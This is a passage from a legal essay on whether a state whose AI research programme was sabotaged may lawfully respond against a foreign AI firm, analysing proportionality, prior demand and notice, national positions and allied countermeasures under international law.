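The injury-based reading does not require exact equality. The Commission's 1996 draft said countermeasures "shall not be out of proportion" to the breach and its effects, which resembled the loose test from the Naulilaa award. The final version requires them to be commensurate. The Commission chose this positive wording because it feared a negative one might allow too much latitude.

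Margulies argues that injured states should still have a "margin of appreciation", or some deference to their judgment. He points out that the 1978 arbitrators thought proportionality "can at best be accomplished by approximation". If the law required a countermeasure to match the injury exactly, a cautious state would have to do much less harm than it had suffered to avoid exceeding the limit, and its countermeasure might achieve nothing.

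That is a good reason to tolerate errors in an honest estimate, but a weaker one for letting a state deliberately do more harm than it suffered. Margulies borrows the margin of appreciation from the European Court of Human Rights, where judges review what a government has done, but State A may never face a court. Dias notes that the injured state makes the first assessment of proportionality, but that state is responsible for the consequences if its measure is disproportionate.

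### The outage and the deletion in figures

State A lost $400 million and three months to State B's attack. Suppose the 30-day outage would cost the firm $300 million, while the models that State A could delete are worth $6 billion. In the outage, the firm would lose three-quarters as much money as State A did and about a third as much time. Deletion would cost the firm fifteen times as much as State A lost. No tribunal has set a maximum ratio, but State A could defend the outage even on a strict reading of Article 51. It would struggle to defend deletion under any test.

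These figures assume that State B's service carried out the destructive attack. If State B only failed to stop a criminal gang, State A has to measure its response against that failure. If State B only copied the models, State A has to estimate what it lost when they ceased to be secret, and a $300 million outage is harder to justify. If the attack is still going on, State A's injury grows with each corrupted run, and so does the harm it may do in response.

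### What three months of research are worth

State A might say that the $400 million leaves out its main loss, which is time. But it is hard to put a price on three months of AI research. A public programme may have no sales from which to calculate lost profit. The delay may also do little harm if competitors make no progress, but a great deal if one of them reaches an important result first. State A may not know which has happened when it decides how to respond.

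One practical way to value the delay is to estimate the cost of catching up. If $200 million of additional computing power would put the programme back on schedule, State A could reasonably estimate its total injury at $600 million. This method does not work for every delay, because researchers sometimes need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

Whatever price State A puts on its own time, it should also put a price on the firm's. Suppose that a month of research is worth the same to both, and that the firm would need nine months to replace the deleted models. The totals, in billions of dollars, would be:

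| Value of State A's three months | State A's total injury | Harm from the outage | Harm from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 21 |

On these assumptions, the outage does less harm than the attack, whatever value is placed on a lost month, because the firm loses less money and less time than State A did. Deletion does more harm because the firm loses more of both. State A therefore cannot justify deletion by placing a very high value on the three months it lost, since the firm's nine months would then be worth even more.

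The $6 billion might already include the value of the nine months. If so, nine months would be worth at most $6 billion, and three months at most $2 billion. State A's total injury would be no more than $2.4 billion, and deletion would still do at least two and a half times as much harm. State A could argue that a ratio of that size passes the Naulilaa test, but deletion would remain objectionable because it is irreversible.

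### If the firm is much larger

The outage is harder to justify if the firm is larger. If the firm lost $100 million a day instead of $10 million, a 30-day outage would cost it $3 billion, or seven and a half times State A's financial loss. The firm's losses would match State A's $400 million after four days.

A month of the firm's research may also be worth more than a month of State A's. If it is worth up to three times as much and the outage costs $300 million, the outage still does less harm than the attack. If it is worth more than that, the comparison depends on the dollar value placed on research time.

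Proportionality under Article 51 starts from the injury suffered, so a giant company's ability to bear a large loss is a weak argument for inflicting one. State A has a better argument if it is a small country and $400 million is a large part of its research budget, because the breach is then graver. That might justify somewhat more than $400 million of harm, but not $3 billion, so State A should shorten the outage. State B's government may come under considerable pressure even if its largest AI company is down for only a few days.

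### If the lead in AI counts

State A may say that it lost not only three months but also its lead in AI. International law gives no state a right to be ahead, so the lead is not in itself one of the "rights in question". But it can still be relevant because the Commission considers the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects. If sovereignty protects State A's control over its national programme, the programme's strategic value makes the breach more serious.

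The 1978 decision also helps State A, because the arbitrators gave weight to a principle that mattered beyond the immediate dispute. State A could argue that all governments have an interest in being able to train AI models without sabotage. However, the outage it caused in response would interfere with that same interest in State B.

Proportionality also takes into account the rights of the responsible state, here State B. If State A's lead in AI makes State B's attack graver, any lead State B has makes an outage at its best AI firm graver too. This argument helps State A most if State A led the field and the firm is a minor competitor. If the firm is the main source of State B's lead, the argument may make even a $300 million outage harder to defend.

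### If customers lose money too

An outage at an AI company may cost its customers more than it costs the company. Suppose businesses in State B lose another $500 million in 30 days because their software depends on the firm's models. The total harm is then $800 million, twice State A's financial loss. If the losses build up evenly, they pass State A's $400 million after 15 days.

State A should count foreseeable losses among the firm's customers. The 1978 arbitrators compared the airlines' losses, not those of their passengers, but they did not say that losses to others were irrelevant, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice referred to the "effects of a countermeasure" as a whole. By the same reasoning, State A may count what its own ministries and businesses lost because of State B's attack.

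Harm to customers in other countries may also be relevant. The Commission says the position of other affected states may be considered, even when the countermeasure breaches no obligation to them.

Some harm may outlast the outage. Margulies gives the example of an attack that temporarily blocks a financial network. People who cannot trade may miss a sharp rise or fall in share prices, and restoring the network does not give them that chance back. Added together, such losses can make a temporary measure disproportionate. A customer of the AI firm could similarly miss a contract deadline during the outage and lose the work for good.

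### Predicting the spillover

State A has to judge proportionality before it acts, so it has to forecast the outage's effects. Dias urges particular precaution in cyber operations because of the risk of spillover. According to Margulies, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* calls for "considerable care" and a "full assessment", which includes mapping the target system and reviewing relevant intelligence.

State A would need to find out which customers have a substitute, as well as what else runs on the firm's computers. Schmitt says the care a state must take depends partly on how severe the injury is and how much more damage a delay would cause. State A may have to act on incomplete information if State B's service is still corrupting training runs, but it has little excuse for doing so if the attack ended weeks ago.

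Margulies would also require states, where feasible, to study an adversary's networks in advance, use more than one system to check an automated operation, help repair unnecessary damage, and regularly review how their software performs. He argues that these steps are evidence of due care under existing law, and he says the law is moving toward a separate duty to take them. He also cites the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which advises against cyber operations that unnecessarily inconvenience civilians, though one critic considers this American policy rather than law.

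Studying the firm in advance can itself create a legal problem. On the African Union's view of sovereignty, State A would commit a breach by entering the firm's network to map it, and could not excuse this as a countermeasure if State B had not yet attacked. State A could reduce this risk by relying on public information about the firm's data centres and customers until it had a breach to respond to.

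Even a careful forecast may be wrong. Dias says that anyone judging proportionality later should consider the circumstances the injured state faced when it acted. State A would therefore have a better defence if it had recorded its estimate and the reasons for it. It should also monitor the outage and end it early if the losses far exceed the forecast.

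## Whether the attacker must be warned first

A reversible, proportionate outage can still be unlawful if State A begins it without warning. Article 52(1) of the ILC Articles requires State A first to call on State B to stop its breach or repair the injury, to notify State B that it has decided to take countermeasures, and to offer to negotiate. Most governments accept the prior demand, at least in principle. Many have objected to the notice and the offer to negotiate, and for cyber operations a few would sometimes drop even the demand.

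*Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) records the views of a European and a Chinese team of lawyers. The European team considers that a state commits a wrongful act of its own if it takes countermeasures without meeting the procedural conditions.

### What each step is for

The requirement of a prior demand has the firmest basis in earlier decisions. The Naulilaa arbitrators held that a reprisal was unlawful unless a demand had first been made and failed. In the Danube dams case, the International Court of Justice also required the injured state to have called on the other state to stop its breach or make reparation. According to Dias, James Crawford thought this requirement followed from the purpose of countermeasures, which is to induce compliance. A state may not know that it is in breach, and a countermeasure is unnecessary if the state would have complied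 when asked.

The demand addresses what State B has done, and the notice addresses State A's planned response. The International Law Commission requires notice because countermeasures can have serious consequences and the other state should have a chance to reconsider. According to Chen and colleagues, State A does not have to say which countermeasure it has chosen, though a specific threat may be more persuasive.

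The offer to negotiate reflects the general duty to settle disputes peacefully. A state may take countermeasures during negotiations, so State A need not wait for the talks to fail.

The 1978 air services dispute suggests that advance notice can work. The American order against Air France had a fixed starting date, and the two governments agreed to arbitrate the day before it was due to take effect. But France could not have protected the Los Angeles route by acting quickly, whereas an AI firm that expects an attack can disconnect its systems or repair the weakness that State A planned to use.

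When the Commission was drafting the Articles, several governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, rejected a strict duty to give notice and offer talks before taking countermeasures. Dias therefore doubts that this part of Article 52 entirely reflects customary law. She would keep both steps as the general rule, but let a state omit them if they would defeat the measure's purpose and the dispute could still be settled peacefully. The 1978 arbitrators said that a genuine effort to resolve the dispute should accompany countermeasures, which does not necessarily require the effort to come first.

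### How little a demand needs

A state can make its demand informally. The Commission says that notice of a claim need not be in writing, and cites a case that Nauru brought against Australia over land damaged by phosphate mining. Australia objected that Nauru had waited too long. The International Court of Justice rejected the objection, taking into account that Nauru's president had raised the matter with Australian ministers and, according to press reports, in a speech on independence day. The case was about delay, not countermeasures, but the Commission takes it to show that Australia's knowledge of the claim was enough.

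Dias goes further and suggests that even a very general condemnation of the breach might be enough. An injured state could also rely on its earlier condemnation of a recurring violation, or on a collective protest such as the UN General Assembly's 2022 resolution on Russia's aggression against Ukraine.

That is persuasive when the injured state wants an obvious attack to stop, because the other state can tell from the condemnation what it has to do. It is less persuasive when the injured state wants reparation. Article 52 refers to the rules on notice of claims, and the Commission says in its commentary that a state does not make such a claim just by criticising or protesting against a breach. It has to ask for something specific, such as compensation. For example, if State A's president only calls the attack on the AI programme "unacceptable", State B does not know that State A wants $400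 million in compensation.

State A should identify the attack and say what it wants, including the return of any copied models. State B owes only what the law requires, even if State A demands more, but it will know what would settle the dispute.

State A does not have to publish its evidence, but Norway says the responsible state should learn the grounds on which it is being blamed, according to CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, a collection of national positions.

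### Urgent countermeasures

Under Article 52(2), an injured state may take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights" without first giving notice or offering to negotiate. The Commission was thinking of freezes on bank accounts, since a state that refuses to stop or pay could, if warned, move its money out of the injured state before the freeze took effect.

Article 52's exception for urgent countermeasures applies "notwithstanding paragraph 1(b)", which requires notice and an offer to negotiate. It does not cover the prior demand, which is in paragraph 1(a). The difference is practical because a demand for payment does not announce an asset freeze, and the injured state can act immediately after making the demand. An earlier draft of Article 52 suggested this sequence for urgent cases.

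Past practice mostly supports the text. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who led the Commission's work before Crawford, found in 1992 that states had made a demand first in the great majority of the incidents he reviewed, even when the matter was urgent. States had occasionally frozen assets without a prior demand, but he explained that they were already in an open dispute and had exchanged accusations, so a demand would have been unnecessary.

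A countermeasure can be urgent even after the original attack has ended. The rights that Article 52(2) protects include the right to take countermeasures, which State A could lose if the firm closed the only way into its systems. State A could therefore argue that causing an outage is urgent weeks after State B's service has withdrawn. The argument is weaker if State A could put as much pressure on State B by suspending payments it owes that state, because it would not need surprise to preserve its rights.

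A theft may be more urgent than a completed attack, because a warning would give State B's service time to move its copies of State A's models to machines that State A cannot reach. If the theft breached international law, State A has good reason to begin deleting the copies without notice. Even the demand might alert the service, but State A could send it minutes before the operation begins.

### Governments that would sometimes drop the demand

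In May 2024, Dias counted at least five states that would not always require a prior demand: the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica. She describes all five as making an exception for urgent cases, but their reasons differ.

Switzerland says that a state must in principle call for the violation to end and announce its measures, with possible exceptions for cyber operations that require an immediate response. Costa Rica describes all three steps as customary law intended to avoid escalation, but it also makes an exception.

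The British exception is potentially much wider because it depends on secrecy rather than speed. In 2021 the United Kingdom said that a state may not have to give prior notice, including a call to comply, when it responds to a covert intrusion or when its countermeasure depends on covert capabilities. It added that acting without notice must be necessary and proportionate to the purpose of inducing compliance. Many cyber operations fit one of those two descriptions, so the exception could apply more often than the rule. A British government could even claim it for an outage it had spent months preparing.

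The Czech Republic takes the opposite position. Dias cites its 2024 paper as support for applying the demand as strictly in cyberspace as elsewhere. Austria also distinguishes the two steps. In a 2024 position reproduced by CCDCOE, it says that a state must call for an end to the conduct and for reparation, but that the notice requirement may not apply to urgent countermeasures. The European and Chinese teams both read Article 52 this way.

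Other governments are harder to classify. France, the Netherlands, Israel, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland have relaxed or questioned the duty to give notice without saying clearly whether they would also drop the demand. Norway, for example, describes a single notification that covers the violation, the grounds for attribution and the planned countermeasures, and then says that a state may act without "such notification" if giving it would reveal sensitive methods. Read literally, this exception might excuse the demand as well.

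More governments have published positions since May 2024, including Thailand and South Korea in July 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. The five states are therefore a minimum from 2024, and the current total may be higher. But more positions do not necessarily mean more agreement on warning. According to the Asan Institute, a South Korean research organisation, the positions published by July 2025 mostly set out general views and leave open how the law applies to particular situations.

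Dias rightly concludes that the demand is still a condition and that changing this would require more state practice. The five governments reasonably worry about losing time or surprise, but a short demand immediately before the operation would meet most of that concern. State A would also take a considerable legal risk by omitting the demand, because many states might then regard the outage as an unprovoked breach by State A.

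### The case for secrecy

Israel argues that advance notice is more realistic in trade disputes, where a warning gives one state time to reconsider without preventing the other from acting. In cyberspace, events can move fast, and a target that expects an operation may thwart it. Norway and the United Kingdom add that a warning could expose the methods a state depends on. If State A reveals that it can enter the firm's network, the firm may find the weakness, and other governments may repair the same weakness in their own systems.

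These are good reasons for surprise and for keeping a technique secret, but weaker reasons for State A to hide its responsibility after the operation has begun. The European team in *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* would allow a state to act without notice to protect sensitive methods, but only if it then notifies the responsible state and ends the measure once the urgency has passed. The Chinese team would require notice at the same time as the operation or promptly afterwards. It argues that the responsible state must be able to perceive a countermeasure, or the measure gives it no reason to correct its conduct.

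The Chinese team's argument is convincing for measures that work by pressure. State B might guess who caused an unexplained outage, especially if State A had demanded $400 million the week before. But it could not be sure, or know whether paying would restore the firm's systems. It might even retaliate against State C by mistake.

The argument is less convincing for measures that stop an attack directly. Norway gives the example of a cyber operation that disrupts another state's ability to interfere in an election. The interference stops whether or not the attacker understands why its computers have failed. Disabling the servers behind the attack on State A's programme would also work without that understanding, but shutting down the uninvolved firm would not.

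### Corrupted training and an announced outage

Covertly corrupting the firm's training depends on secrecy throughout, not just at the start. Suppose State A alters the training data on 1 June and the firm saves a copy of its model every day. If State A admits this on 2 June, the firm can restore the 31 May copy and lose about a day's work. If State A waits until 1 September, the firm may lose three months' work, but State B will have been under no pressure to comply during that time.

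A prior demand would not solve this problem, because State B might refuse it and notice no consequence while the firm's engineers blamed their own code for the poor results.

State A does not need to keep its responsibility for the outage secret, because the outage puts more pressure on State B once State B knows who is responsible and how to end it. If the attack is over, State A could send its demand on 1 June, offer talks and ask for an answer by 8 June. If State B refused, State A could give notice of countermeasures without naming the firm or the method, and shut the firm down on 10 June. It should then tell State B that it is responsible and that it will restore access when State B pays.

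This timetable preserves some surprise, since State B may have many companies and government systems to protect. If notice would still allow the firm to block the operation, State A could wait until the outage begins to give notice and rely on Article 52(2). It should not use that exception merely for convenience.

If State B's service is still corrupting the programme's work, State A does not have to wait a week. It could demand that the attack stop, start the outage the same afternoon, and give notice and offer talks immediately afterwards. Dias points out that the states can still settle the dispute peacefully even if the notice and the offer come after the measure.

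### When a court has the case

A state must suspend countermeasures while the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions, but only if the breach has ceased. According to Dias, most states and scholars accept the rule in that form. A pending case therefore does not by itself take away State A's right to respond while State B's service remains active in the programme's systems. Whether countermeasures are still appropriate depends on the circumstances, including whether State B could exploit delays in the proceedings.

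The duty seldom applies to disputes like the test case because a court usually needs both states' consent. State B may deny the attack and refuse to let judges examine its intelligence service. State A may also prefer not to sue if it would have to reveal how it traced the attack. But if a treaty already obliges the two states to use a particular procedure for the dispute, State A must follow it.

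Proceedings brought by a company do not trigger the duty to suspend countermeasures. If a private laboratory in State A were in arbitration with State B over the same attack, the dispute between the two governments would not be pending before that tribunal. But the Commission says that countermeasures would then be justified only exceptionally. If the laboratory and State B have agreed to arbitrate under the ICSID Convention, State A may not take countermeasures over their dispute unless State B fails to comply with the award.

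## What states have said and done, and whether allies may join in

Customary law forms from what states do and what they accept as law, so governments could settle the disputes over warning, proportionality and private targets. Delerue explains that the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying customary rules require both elements. Practice that states do not accept as law is only a usage, and a belief about the law that no practice supports is "mere aspiration". Governments have said a great deal about cyber countermeasures but have openly taken very few.

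### Who has published a position

The United States published the first national position in September 2012. The United Kingdom followed in 2018, and nine more states in 2019 and 2020. In July 2021 the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) added statements from 15 governments, seven of which had not stated a position before. After UN members had repeatedly agreed that international law applies to cyber operations, their talks turned to how it applies, as UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) describes. Delerue counted 33 national positions in June 2025.

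The African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted a common position on 29 January 2024 that does not mention countermeasures. The Council of the European Union's declaration of 18 November 2024 does not address whether an injured state's allies may take countermeasures.

Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu compared the positions of NATO's 32 members in a 2026 paper, *International Legal Perspectives on Cyber Operations*. According to ComplexDiscovery, they found that 17 allies had published national positions and ten more were covered only by the EU declaration. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. The published positions agree that countermeasures must be used to induce compliance rather than to punish, which supports the core of the restrictive view. Kasper and Veersalu caution that the positions differ in detail and that silence on an issue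 does not mean agreement.

The Commission treats an express public statement about what the law permits as the clearest evidence of what a state accepts as law. But most national positions are general papers that weren't written in response to a particular dispute, a practice Delerue considers relatively unprecedented. A government can endorse a broad right to countermeasures in such a paper without having to use that right or face its use by others. Governments also give their papers different weight. Denmark calls its paper an official position, while Switzerland calls its own "neither exhaustive nor conclusive".

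### What the positions say about uninvolved systems

Switzerland gives the permissive view its best official support. According to the collection *Countermeasures*, Switzerland says that a state may sometimes break into foreign computers that were not the source of the original attack, but only to make the responsible state stop its unlawful conduct. Switzerland does not say whether this extends to private companies that had no part in the attack. If it does, it would cover the AI firm's computers.

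Denmark starts from a stricter rule, that a state must direct countermeasures against state organs or others whose acts are attributable to the responsible state. It adds that this "does not necessarily exclude" action against a non-state actor in some circumstances, but does not describe them. Norway says that countermeasures may only target the responsible state. That would protect the firm if "target" has its ordinary meaning, but if Norway means the state under pressure, which Schmitt calls the object of the countermeasure, State A could still act against a private company. State A can cite Switzerland and perhaps Denmark, but neither has said that a state may shut down an innocent business.

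Some states' positions make countermeasures harder to justify once State B's attack is over. Denmark allows countermeasures only while the other state continues its illegal acts, and Finland says that states should normally take them while the wrongful act is ongoing. The Czech Republic defines countermeasures as a response to an ongoing breach. Yet all three also mention reparation, which would make little sense as an aim of countermeasures if the right to take them always ended with the attack. One way to reconcile these statements is to treat a refusal to pay as a continuing breach of the duty to make reparation. State A should make that argument explicitly, because a government that reads the Danish or Czech text literally could object to an outage that began after State B's service had withdrawn.

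Germany and Austria have addressed how states may prepare for countermeasures. Germany would let a state explore another state's networks to find options for a countermeasure and assess side effects, provided this reconnaissance meets the conditions for countermeasures. State A could rely on the German view to map the firm's systems once State B had attacked. Austria says that the law of state responsibility cannot justify planting "logic bombs", malicious code that waits for a trigger, in another state's networks before any breach. On this view, State A could not place such code in the firm's systems in peacetime for possible later use.

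### The fear that countermeasures favour strong states

Six of the 33 states that Delerue surveyed did not mention countermeasures: China, Cuba, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Pakistan. Brazil questioned them in 2021, saying that the Commission's articles on countermeasures went beyond existing customary law. It also recalled that several states had criticised countermeasures as open to abuse because states are materially unequal.

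Brazil also gave reasons for particular caution in cyberspace. States differ in their ability to trace an attack or to check another government's accusation. An attacker can disguise an operation so that the victim retaliates against someone innocent. An exchange of cyber operations may also move so fast that it leads to physical conflict. Brazil asked for further discussion of whether countermeasures are lawful, in cyberspace and elsewhere, and did not reject them outright.

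Its doubts about custom are more convincing for the detailed conditions on countermeasures than for the basic right to take them, which international tribunals have accepted. Its concern about inequality applies to the test case, because few governments could both prove who corrupted a training run and break into a well-defended AI company. A weaker state may answer a cyber attack by other means, such as suspending payments or treaty rights, but those measures may do little harm to a much larger economy. James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the ILC Articles, later acknowledged that countermeasures remained "deeply controversial" because of their association with power politics and gunboat diplomacy.

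In 2001 China accepted countermeasures in general but wanted restrictions to prevent abuse. In 2017 a Chinese representative told a UN committee that countries should "avoid introducing force, deterrence and countermeasures into cyberspace", partly to prevent an arms race. Chen and colleagues report that China no longer strongly opposes cyber countermeasures and usually stays silent about them. One reason is its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which allows the government to freeze foreigners' property and forbid dealings with them. Some of those measures may breach trade agreements, so China may need the law of countermeasures to justify them.

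Support for countermeasures extends beyond Western states. In 2021 Russia accepted that an injured state can take them, subject to limits that include the bans on force and on violating fundamental human rights.

The European and Chinese lawyers who wrote the report with Chen agree that the law of countermeasures is customary, but disagree about whether it automatically permits cyber countermeasures. The European team applies the general rules unless states develop special ones. The Chinese team compares the problem to electronic signatures, which the law accepts only if they identify the signer and show intention as well as handwriting does. It argues that cyber countermeasures should likewise be lawful only if the safeguards against abuse work as well online as they do elsewhere, but thinks it is hard to give a definite answer while states still disagree about those safeguards.

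The European team has the better argument about current law, because a rule that applies to trade, aviation and rivers does not need a separate exception for each new technology. But the Chinese team is right that some Western governments rely on the general rules for their right to take countermeasures while assuming, without support, that the conditions are looser in cyberspace. To drop the requirement of a prior demand, for instance, they need evidence that customary law has changed.

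Some critics and supporters are still looking for common ground. In the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security, Switzerland spoke for 33 states, including Brazil, Egypt and Ghana. According to a UN transcript, the group said that clarifying how international law applies in practice was central to the forum's work.

### What states have done

By mid-2025, according to Delerue, no state had publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, although some may have carried one out in secret.

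No government defended Stuxnet as a countermeasure, and one that tried would have faced the objection that the operation was a use of force. Stuxnet is evidence that states are able and willing to sabotage industrial equipment, but not that they believe they have a legal right to do so.

Costa Rica's response to the 2022 ransomware attacks is also weak evidence, because its refusal to pay and its requests for help breached no obligation and so needed no excuse. But in its national position a year later, Costa Rica took one of the broadest views of countermeasures that any government has published, including a right for other states to take them at the victim's request.

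Governments more often answer cyber operations with sanctions. The European Union's Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox provides diplomatic measures and sanctions for this purpose, and lawyers often classify them as retorsion. If a travel ban breaches no obligation to the other state, a government can impose one without taking a position on whether it may also take countermeasures.

States have been more open about measures that do not involve hacking. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their land, sea and air routes to Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism and breaking agreements made in Riyadh. They later described these measures as countermeasures before the International Court of Justice. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument also relies openly on the doctrine of countermeasures, but as a response to economic pressure. Both examples support a right to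 withhold trade or transit, but neither involves breaking into a company's computers in another country, which is what State A proposes.

In 2022 the United States acknowledged conducting offensive cyber operations against Russia in support of Ukraine. Commentators have proposed countermeasures as one of several justifications, but a state helping the victim of an invasion could also invoke collective self-defence. The law of armed conflict, rather than the law of countermeasures, governs wartime strikes on data centres.

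### What silence can prove

A government may stay silent about its own operation because it thinks the operation was unlawful, or because it wants to protect its methods, avoid escalation or keep its legal options open. So neither the absence of declared cyber countermeasures nor the use of covert sabotage shows what states think the law permits.

Other governments' silence can count as acceptance. CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* (2025) warns states of this risk, according to HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook*. But under the Commission's 2018 conclusions, silence is evidence of acceptance only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. For example, Kenya's failure to reply to a speech in Tallinn is not enough to show that it accepts Estonia's view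 of countermeasures.

If State A openly shut down the firm and told the UN that this was a countermeasure, governments with large AI companies would have reason to object. Their silence over several such cases could begin to count as acceptance. If State A covertly corrupted the firm's training instead, other governments would not know to object. Secret operations therefore do little to change the law, however many states carry them out.

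### Three ways an ally might take part

An ally might want to take countermeasures of its own because the injured state has asked for help. Delerue calls these "collective countermeasures". It might instead want to help with the injured state's countermeasure. The ally might also have a legal interest of its own, because the breach violated an obligation owed to every state, such as the ban on genocide, or a treaty obligation owed to a group that includes the ally. Delerue calls responses on either ground "third-party countermeasures". He finds that governments and scholars often confuse the two terms.

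Allies can also respond in many ways that are lawful without being justified as countermeasures. In Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 17*, a fictional victim asks its allies to blame the attacker publicly, impose travel bans and asset freezes on the individuals involved, and take collective countermeasures. Publicly blaming the attacker breaches no general obligation, and neither do travel bans in most cases. The dispute over collective countermeasures concerns acts that would otherwise be unlawful.

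The main judicial authority is the *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986. The United States said it had acted to defend El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, whose armed opponents Nicaragua was allegedly supporting. The International Court of Justice rejected this claim of collective self-defence, partly because those states had not asked for American help. It also said that Nicaragua's alleged conduct could have justified countermeasures only by its victims, not by the United States.

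Delerue suggests that the court might have decided differently if the United States had not used force, or if the victims had asked for help. The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with the judgment. The court said that a third state could not take countermeasures, and "particularly" not forcible ones, which implies that it rejected peaceful ones too. The second is more plausible, and Crawford made the same point. But the court's reasoning depended on which state had been wronged, and a request for help does not change that.

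In 2001 the Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves the right of some uninjured states to take "lawful measures" over breaches of obligations owed to a group of states or to all states. Some scholars argue that these include countermeasures, because a valid countermeasure is not wrongful. That reasoning is circular, since it assumes that an uninjured state can take a valid countermeasure.

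### What governments say about allies

Estonia reopened the debate in May 2019, when President Kersti Kaljulaid said it was "furthering the position" that uninjured states may take countermeasures to support a victim. Her wording suggests that she was calling for the law to change. By 2021 Estonia was describing individual and collective measures as existing rights. Delerue classifies the published views as follows:

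| State | Acting for a victim at its request | Answering a breach owed to a group or to all states |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia (2019, 2021) | Favoured in 2019, permitted in 2021 | No view |
| France (2019) | Not permitted | No view |
| New Zealand (2020) | In favour | No view |
| Canada (2022) | Not permitted | No view |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Poland (2022) | No view | Permitted |
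| Denmark (2023) | Unclear | In favour |
| Ireland (2023) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Austria (2024) | No view | Permitted |
| Colombia (2025) | No view | Permitted |

Of the six states that clearly support countermeasures by uninjured states, only Estonia, Ireland and Costa Rica accept the form that State A's allies would probably need. Ireland's support is uncertain because Ireland refers in particular to violations of peremptory norms. In Delerue's survey, eleven states took a position and 22 did not. Seven of the eleven belong to the UN's Western European and Others Group, and none is African or Asian.

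Supporters argue that the present rule is unfair to weaker states. Between 27 April and 18 May 2007, denial-of-service attacks disrupted Estonian government, banking and media websites. They probably did not amount to an armed attack, so Estonia's allies could not have used force to defend it. If allies could not take countermeasures either, a small state might have to face a much stronger attacker alone. Delerue shares Corn and Jensen's concern that this restriction tempts victims to call an incident an armed attack.

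Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) argue that collective self-defence and collective countermeasures share a legal basis in the ban on aggression and the due diligence obligations that result from it. They propose a four-factor test for when states may use collective countermeasures. A clear test would help to prevent abuse, but the ban on aggression is an awkward basis for responding to the many cyber operations that are far less serious, and corrupting one training run is hard to describe as aggression.

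A request from the victim is also a weak safeguard if the victim depends on a powerful ally and cannot easily refuse to make one. Several states might then attack the same company over one injury, each relying on evidence that it could not check. Chen and colleagues' European and Chinese teams disagree about much else, but both think it sounder to assume for now that uninjured states may not take countermeasures. That is the best reading of current law, at least for breaches that injure only one state. Estonia's argument is a good reason to change the law, but too few governments have accepted it to show that the law has changed.

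### If an ally hosts State A's computing

Suppose State A's programme trains its models in a data centre in State D, an ally. State B's service enters the data centre, corrupts the training run and disables some of the machines. State D may then have been injured too. Slovenia, for example, treats an intended loss of functionality as a violation of sovereignty, whether the infrastructure is public or private. On that view, State D can take countermeasures in its own right, without relying on the disputed doctrine of collective countermeasures.

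State D's response must still be proportionate to its own injury. If the data centre's owner lost $20 million in repairs and rent, State D could not also count State A's $400 million loss. An outage costing the AI firm $10 million a day would match State D's financial loss after two days. State D might justify a slightly longer outage because of the gravity of the intrusion, but not 30 days. If the service only altered State A's data and left the machines working normally, many governments would doubt that State D had suffered any breach.

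Even if State D was not injured, it could help State A. Canada does not accept collective countermeasures, but says that other states may assist an injured state that lacks technical or legal expertise, as long as the injured state alone decides how to respond. State D could analyse the malware, supply software or let State A use its computers to cause a lawful outage. This addresses much of the concern that weaker states cannot respond effectively alone, without letting every ally act independently.

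Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, a state is responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act if the act would also be wrongful had the helping state committed it. If State A's outage is a valid countermeasure, it is not wrongful, so Article 16 does not make a state responsible for assisting. But if State D knowingly helps State A delete the firm's models, it may share responsibility, because the law of countermeasures does not excuse that operation. Chen and colleagues warn that even training and equipping another state's cyber forces may raise this problem.

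If State D's own cyber unit shuts down the firm, the shutdown is ordinarily State D's act and requires a separate justification. Under Article 6, however, the unit's conduct counts as State A's if State D places the unit at State A's disposal to exercise State A's governmental authority. According to the Commission's commentary, State A must have exclusive direction and control of the unit, so officers who still take orders from their own capital would not qualify. Delerue notes that states have said little about such arrangements in cyberspace.

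State D probably cannot rely on an obligation owed to all states, because sabotaging an AI programme ordinarily injures particular states. Austria accepts countermeasures in response to breaches of such obligations, but says that cyber activities would rarely breach one, giving the example of a state's online campaign inciting genocide. State D's position could change if States A, B and D had all joined a treaty protecting AI infrastructure, because State B might then owe its treaty obligation to every party. Even then, Article 54 leaves open whether State D could take countermeasures to enforce it.

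State D's safest option may be retorsion. Slovenia says that restricting another state's access to servers on Slovenian territory would be retorsion. If the AI firm rents computers in State D, State D could cut off its access, provided no trade, investment or other agreement protects it. That might slow the firm as much as a cyber operation would, but State D would be acting on its own territory and would not have to prove that State B had broken the law.
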